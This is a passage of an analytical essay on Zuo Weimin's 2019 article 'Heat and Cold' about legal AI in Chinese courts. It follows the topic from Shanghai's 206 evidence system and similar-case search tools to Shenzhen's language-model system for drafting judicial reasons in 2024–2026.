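The SPC gave three reasons for publishing fewer judgments. It said that the site was hard to search and that judgments exposed private information. As a result, some workers who had sued an employer could not find another job, and some companies had trouble borrowing. The SPC also saw a security risk in companies crawling the site and building products from the data. Privacy is the strongest reason. Poor search is a reason to improve the search function rather than publish less, and the security argument puts scholars in a difficult position because they collect judgments with the same kind of software as the companies.

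The SPC announced two new collections. One gathers judgments from all four levels of court for analysis, but only court staff and police can use it, Josephine Ma reported in the South China Morning Post. The other, which is public, opened with about 3,700 rulings, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's top court launches new database of verdicts*, and held more than 5,300 by March 2026. Because the SPC selects these cases as worth following, they can guide judges but are nearly useless for estimating what courts ordinarily do.

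Caixin's *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings* (2026) reports that courts in several regions routinely hid judges' names and case numbers in online judgments, and that the SPC ordered them to stop in January 2026 after a public backlash. Researchers need the names to compare individual judges, and the method for estimating missing cases depends on the case numbers.

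Zuo's belief about volume has held up, since Wu and Yang counted more than 166 million judgments on the site by July 2026. The claim about openness has not held up, because the fullest collection is now on the courts' internal network. It may help officials there and perhaps the AI tools they commission, but an outside scholar needs a partner in the courts to get access to it.

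## Writing on AI in the courts, from 2018

"Heat and Cold" mentions three of the experiences that led Zuo to legal AI, meaning software that does or assists legal work. Zuo had reviewed project applications for the Ministry of Science and Technology, many of them about digitising trials, and was astonished by the sums on offer. Zuo had also asked judges in one city what they thought of the software their courts gave them. The third experience was a European conference on empirical legal research, where the organisers spent the whole day before the opening teaching statistics to participants, both senior professors and newcomers.

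The money followed national policy. In March 2017 the premier, Li Keqiang, promised the legislature that the government would support AI, and on 20 July the State Council published a plan for "new generation" AI that aimed to give China a first-mover advantage. The courts had started earlier. In 2016 Zhou Qiang, then president of the SPC, said they would actively promote AI. The technology company iFlytek later signed a cooperation agreement with the high courts of Shanghai and three nearby provinces.

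Zuo published two articles on the subject in 2018. One, in the *China Law Review*, was about how AI could help courts decide similar cases alike, and Zuo later cited it for the judges' complaints about their software. The other, in the *Tsinghua Law Journal*, covered the prospects of legal AI in China, and Zuo drew on it for an account of American sentencing software. "Heat and Cold", published in *Global Law Review* in 2019, builds on both.

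### Hot talk and cold practice

The "heat" in the title refers to the enthusiasm of officials and scholars. Zuo searched China's main database of academic papers for "law" and "artificial intelligence" and found at most 10–15 papers a year before 2016, then 62 in 2016 and 288 in 2017. Many were about whether an AI could be a legal person, or how AI would affect a particular branch of law. One proposed punishing robots by deleting their data, changing their programs or destroying them.

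Zuo asked judges in "City C" of "Province S", initials that fit Chengdu in Sichuan, about a similar-case system. Such a system shows judges earlier cases like the one before them, to help them decide like cases alike. Some judges said that it couldn't find close matches. Its cases came only from certain provinces, such as Henan and Shandong, and were concentrated in some years and missing from others. Many judges had to use a company's search service on the open internet instead.

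These faults are serious because a judge in Sichuan who wants to know how the local appeal court treats a type of theft learns little from decisions in Henan, and a gap of several years may hide a change in sentencing.

Zuo had less evidence about other places. Some judges in Jiangsu's basic courts said they had not used the province's "smart trial" system. On Shanghai's 206 system, which checks evidence in criminal cases, Zuo quoted the scholar Liu Pinxin, who wrote in 2017 that it mainly reviewed the form of evidence and still had difficulty with the substance. Reviewing form roughly means checking for things like a missing signature on a statement, rather than deciding whether the witness told the truth.

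That is weak evidence for a conclusion about the whole country, and weaker than Zuo usually accepted. He had counted colleagues' citations carefully, but here he did not state how many judges complained, how many were asked, or how they were chosen. The interviews are good evidence that one system was failing some of its users, but not of how common such failures were.

### The comparison with America

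Zuo thought the United States had the opposite pattern, in which officials promoted AI less but courts made more solid use of it. Courts in some states used risk-assessment software, which estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, when deciding on bail or parole. The practice was controversial. Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant, objected that a court had relied on a program's "high risk" rating, and in June 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Zuo guessed that the justices were not yet sure how far courts should use AI, but offered no evidence.

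Most of the other American examples were studies or contests.

| Task | Material | Result, as Zuo reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which defendants are safe to release | More than 150,000 felony cases | 25% fewer people jailed with no more crime, or 20% less crime with no more people jailed |
| Predicting reoffending in New Orleans | 145,000 defendants, 1988–1998 | Risk of reoffending 5–9% lower |
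| Reproducing US Supreme Court rulings | 28,000 decisions and 240,000 votes, 1816–2015 | 70.2% of decisions and 71.9% of votes correct, against 66% for legal scholars |
| Predicting the Supreme Court from the text of its opinions | Past opinions and votes | 79.46% correct |
| Reviewing confidentiality agreements | Five agreements, against 20 lawyers | 95% accuracy in 26 seconds, against 85% in 92 minutes |

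The figures in the first row come from Zuo's summary of a working paper by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, so the paper itself is the more reliable source for them. They are estimates of what would happen if courts adopted the researchers' rule, not results that any court achieved.

Zuo's comparison is lopsided because he judged Chinese software by what its users said about it and American software largely by its test scores, one of which came from the *Daily Mail*. Judges in Wisconsin might have had complaints about their software too. A program that predicts the Supreme Court's decisions is useful to litigants and scholars, but not to the Court. The examples do support Zuo's narrower point that Chinese courts had almost no tools for predicting judgments and Chinese law journals had published no research of this kind.

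### Four causes

Zuo attributed the difference in how China and the West talked about AI to attitudes. He wrote that Westerners worried about their rights and feared AI, partly because of films such as *The Terminator* and warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, while most Chinese people saw it as a useful tool and their government saw it as a way to overtake the West. He attributed the weakness in practice to four other causes.

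The first was a late start. Western researchers had worked on law and AI for decades, but Chinese officials and scholars mostly discovered the subject after AlphaGo beat human champions at the board game Go. Few good engineers chose law over internet companies or finance, and Zuo wrote that most who did had no better option or saw it as temporary.

Zuo also said that few Chinese legal scholars knew statistics or machine learning, so they wrote about how to regulate AI without understanding how it worked. He argued that the technology largely could not succeed without a revolution in legal scholarship.

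The argument about data is harder to follow. Zuo observed that AI does well where records are complete or documents repetitive, which is why Americans tried it on the Supreme Court and on commercial contracts. But Zuo believed that China had more court data than America, despite the gaps in its published judgments. Poor data may explain why a particular system failed, but not why China was behind a country that, by Zuo's own account, had less of it.

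The last cause was the technology. Most products on the Chinese market used general-purpose methods that took little account of law. Specialised efforts had stalled too. Developers were trying to build knowledge graphs, which are searchable maps of concepts and the links between them, but people still had to construct these by hand because attempts to generate them automatically from documents had made no real progress.

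The judges' complaints fit the last two causes best. A system that returns cases only from Henan and Shandong has a data problem, and one that returns poor matches probably has a technical problem. Neither complaint has much to do with law professors' statistical training. Zuo may still have been right that better-trained scholars would have tested such systems sooner, but the interviews provide no evidence either way.

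Zuo wanted legal AI to work. "Heat and Cold" ends with the hope that legal AI will see more use in practice and that this use will be genuine, though Zuo accepted that some areas of law would never suit the technology. Zuo's remedy was to change the "genes" of law schools by bringing in statisticians and computer scientists and teaching courses on legal big data and AI. Zuo had already begun to try this.

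### The case for the 206 system

The court leaders whose enthusiasm for AI Zuo distrusted had their own arguments for it. Cui (2017), then president of Shanghai's high court, argued for the city's AI system in *"Artificial Intelligence" Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative*, written more than a year before Zuo's "Heat and Cold".

In February 2017 Shanghai's Party secretary and Meng Jianzhu, who headed the Communist Party's commission for the police, prosecutors and courts, assigned the high court to build the software. It was meant to support a reform intended to make the trial, rather than the investigation, the centre of criminal procedure. The court worked with iFlytek to draw up standards of evidence for particular crimes, with a separate version for each stage from the opening of a case to the trial. The software reads the documents in a case file, compares them with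 the standard for that stage, and warns of missing items, faulty procedure or contradictions. Police, prosecutors and judges work on the same platform, so the software can warn the police of a mistake before the case goes to trial.

Cui argued that this would prevent wrongful convictions, because errors made at the start of a case tend to persist. The software would also make officials apply one standard instead of their personal judgment, and nobody could corrupt it, because AI has no material desires or feelings.

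The argument about early mistakes is persuasive, but the trial's results were modest. Twenty-five courts, procuratorates and police bodies tried the system on four types of crime from May 2017, and by the end of October they had entered 65 cases with 20,192 pieces of evidence. The software found 48 flaws, about one for every 420 pieces of evidence. Cui did not report how many flaws it missed, how many of its warnings were mistaken, or how many of the 48 a careful prosecutor would have caught anyway. The trial showed that the system could run on real files, but it could not show that the system prevented a wrongful conviction.

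Cui also wrote that judges could no longer do without Shanghai's wider collection of 35 court programs, which received up to 18,000 visits a day. Cui and Zuo could both be right, although their accounts seem to contradict each other directly. Visits show only that people opened a program, and the judges in City C had evidently opened theirs before looking elsewhere.

### Liu Yanhong's attack on AI scholarship

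Liu Yanhong (2019), a law professor at Southeast University in Nanjing, criticised AI-law scholarship more sharply than Zuo did that year. *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* accused China's AI-law scholars of abandoning common sense for fashion. Liu complained that they called anything automatic "AI", even cash machines, which China had had since 1987. In Liu's view, they also worried about false problems. Some treated Sophia, a talking robot to which Saudi Arabia gave citizenship in 2017, as a challenge to the law of persons, when it was a publicity stunt. Others wanted to punish robots by deleting their data. Liu pointed out that repair shops do this every day, and that it cannot punish something that feels no pain.

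Liu had an equally low opinion of AI in the courts, regarding it as a mere convenience. In Liu's view, replacing a typist with speech recognition changed no more than the clerks' earlier move away from handwriting. Liu also argued that developers can build their own prejudices and commercial interests into a system, where the victims will struggle to detect them. This answers Cui's point about corruption, although the article does not name Cui.

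Liu Yanhong does not mention Zuo, but the two agree on a good deal. Both thought that legal scholars were writing about a technology they did not understand. Zuo wanted scholars to learn statistics and computing, while Liu wanted them to return to doctrine. Doctrine is enough to deal with the idea of punishing robots, since anyone who thinks through what punishment is for can see the mistake. It does not help in finding out whether a similar-case system returns the right cases. That requires testing. Liu also asked why courts should want such systems at all. Zuo passed over this question and largely took it for granted that tools for predicting judgments were worth having.

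Yang Yanchao, in *司法裁判における人工知能の応用に関する法理分析*, an article in a Japanese journal of comparative law, cites Zuo's article for a page describing the official push for AI, the "heat" half of the argument, rather than for its criticism.

### Court AI in 2025 and 2026

Zuo's diagnosis predates the large language models that now draft text for judges. In December 2022 the SPC's opinions on judicial AI called for a fairly complete system by 2025 that would noticeably reduce judges' routine work, with larger reductions by 2030. The best-documented result is in Shenzhen, where the intermediate court began a language-model project in 2023 and put its system into use on 28 June 2024. By June 2026 the system had handled material in more than 600,000 cases, according to 第一财经's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026). The SPC has built the Shenzhen system's functions into the national case-handling platform and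 plans a general rollout after trial runs in 23 courts.

The system summarises the facts, identifies the points in dispute and suggests questions for the hearing, but its main use is to draft reasons for decisions. Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models?*, describe a fixed order in which the judge decides the case, the model writes reasons for that decision, and the judge revises them. They say this is arguably the first time a court has systematically used a language model to write judicial opinions.

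Liu Zhuang, one of the two, interviewed about twenty judges and developers in 2024. Liu told 第一财经 that many judges resisted the system at first, but most changed their minds after trying it and came to use it often. One who handled complicated company cases valued it for retaining details that a person might overlook. Judges in small-loan cases had little use for it, because those cases need hardly any reasoning, and some other judges found it weak on the most complex cases.

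So practice in Shenzhen is no longer cold. The evidence has some of the same limits as Zuo's, since it comes from interviews in a single city, which is wealthy and has heavy caseloads. The 600,000 cases show how widely the court has deployed the system, but not how much time it saved or whether the judgments improved. Liu Zhuang also expected slower progress in some central and western cities, where judges have fewer cases and courts may lack the equipment. If City C is Chengdu, it is in the west, but as a provincial capital it may be better equipped than most.

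Some of Zuo's four causes have held up better than others. The complaint about technology looks sound. Shenzhen trained a general Chinese language model further on statutes, judgments, legal scholarship and answers to judges' questions, which is close to the adaptation to law that Zuo found missing. Faith in Chinese data also looks more justified than it did, since China Judgements Online supplied part of the training material. Zuo's warning about what judgments leave out matters less for a program that writes reasons after the judge has decided, because judgments contain reasons.

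The claim about law schools has proved less accurate, since Shenzhen got its system without a revolution in legal scholarship. The court worked with an AI company and released eleven judges to join the project full time. They acted rather like product managers, making sure the software suited their colleagues' work. This supports another of Zuo's criticisms, that the planners of court AI knew too little about what front-line judges needed.

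Zuo's claim that the Chinese public trusts AI also needs qualifying, because people can like AI in general without wanting it in the courts. In a 2025 survey of Chinese internet users cited by 第一财经, fewer than one in five were willing to trust language models in the justice system.

Heavy use of AI tools by judges carries risks. Liu and Li suggest that a model which always produces good arguments for a judge's first view may entrench that judge's mistakes. Their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence, so this remains a plausible worry. Chen Bing and Xu Qidi (2026), in *人工智能司法应用须守住人本底线*, warn of automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's suggestions less carefully because they look authoritative. They add that even sorting similar cases affects what a judge reads first. If they are right, the similar-case system that Zuo wanted to improve would influence decisions more as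 it got better, and judges would need a way to notice what it left out.

Officials have meanwhile become more guarded. In March 2026 the SPC's president, Zhang Jun, told the legislature that the courts must develop AI for trials steadily and prudently, that it must remain an assistant, and that only judges can bear responsibility for judgments, as Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports. The 2022 opinions had already barred AI from replacing judges, so the warning doesn't show that the tools had failed, and the court went on testing them. But it rules out one possible reading of Zuo's American comparison, in which Chinese courts would catch up by letting software predict outcomes and then following the predictions.

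Zuo does not seem to have wanted that either. The 2022 Nankai lecture, which described court AI as auxiliary, is compatible with the 2019 article, though the emphasis had moved from how little the tools did to what they should be allowed to do.

In November 2026 Zuo was one of the scholars the SPC consulted on draft rules for AI-assisted trials. The SPC's *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026) records agreement that quality must come before speed and that courts must never push ahead blindly to create a stir or be first. Zuo had objected to much the same thing in 2019. Speakers also asked the SPC to consult more front-line judges and involve more AI specialists, which fits Zuo's earlier arguments. But the SPC did not say who made these remarks, so Zuo's view of the new language models remains unclear.
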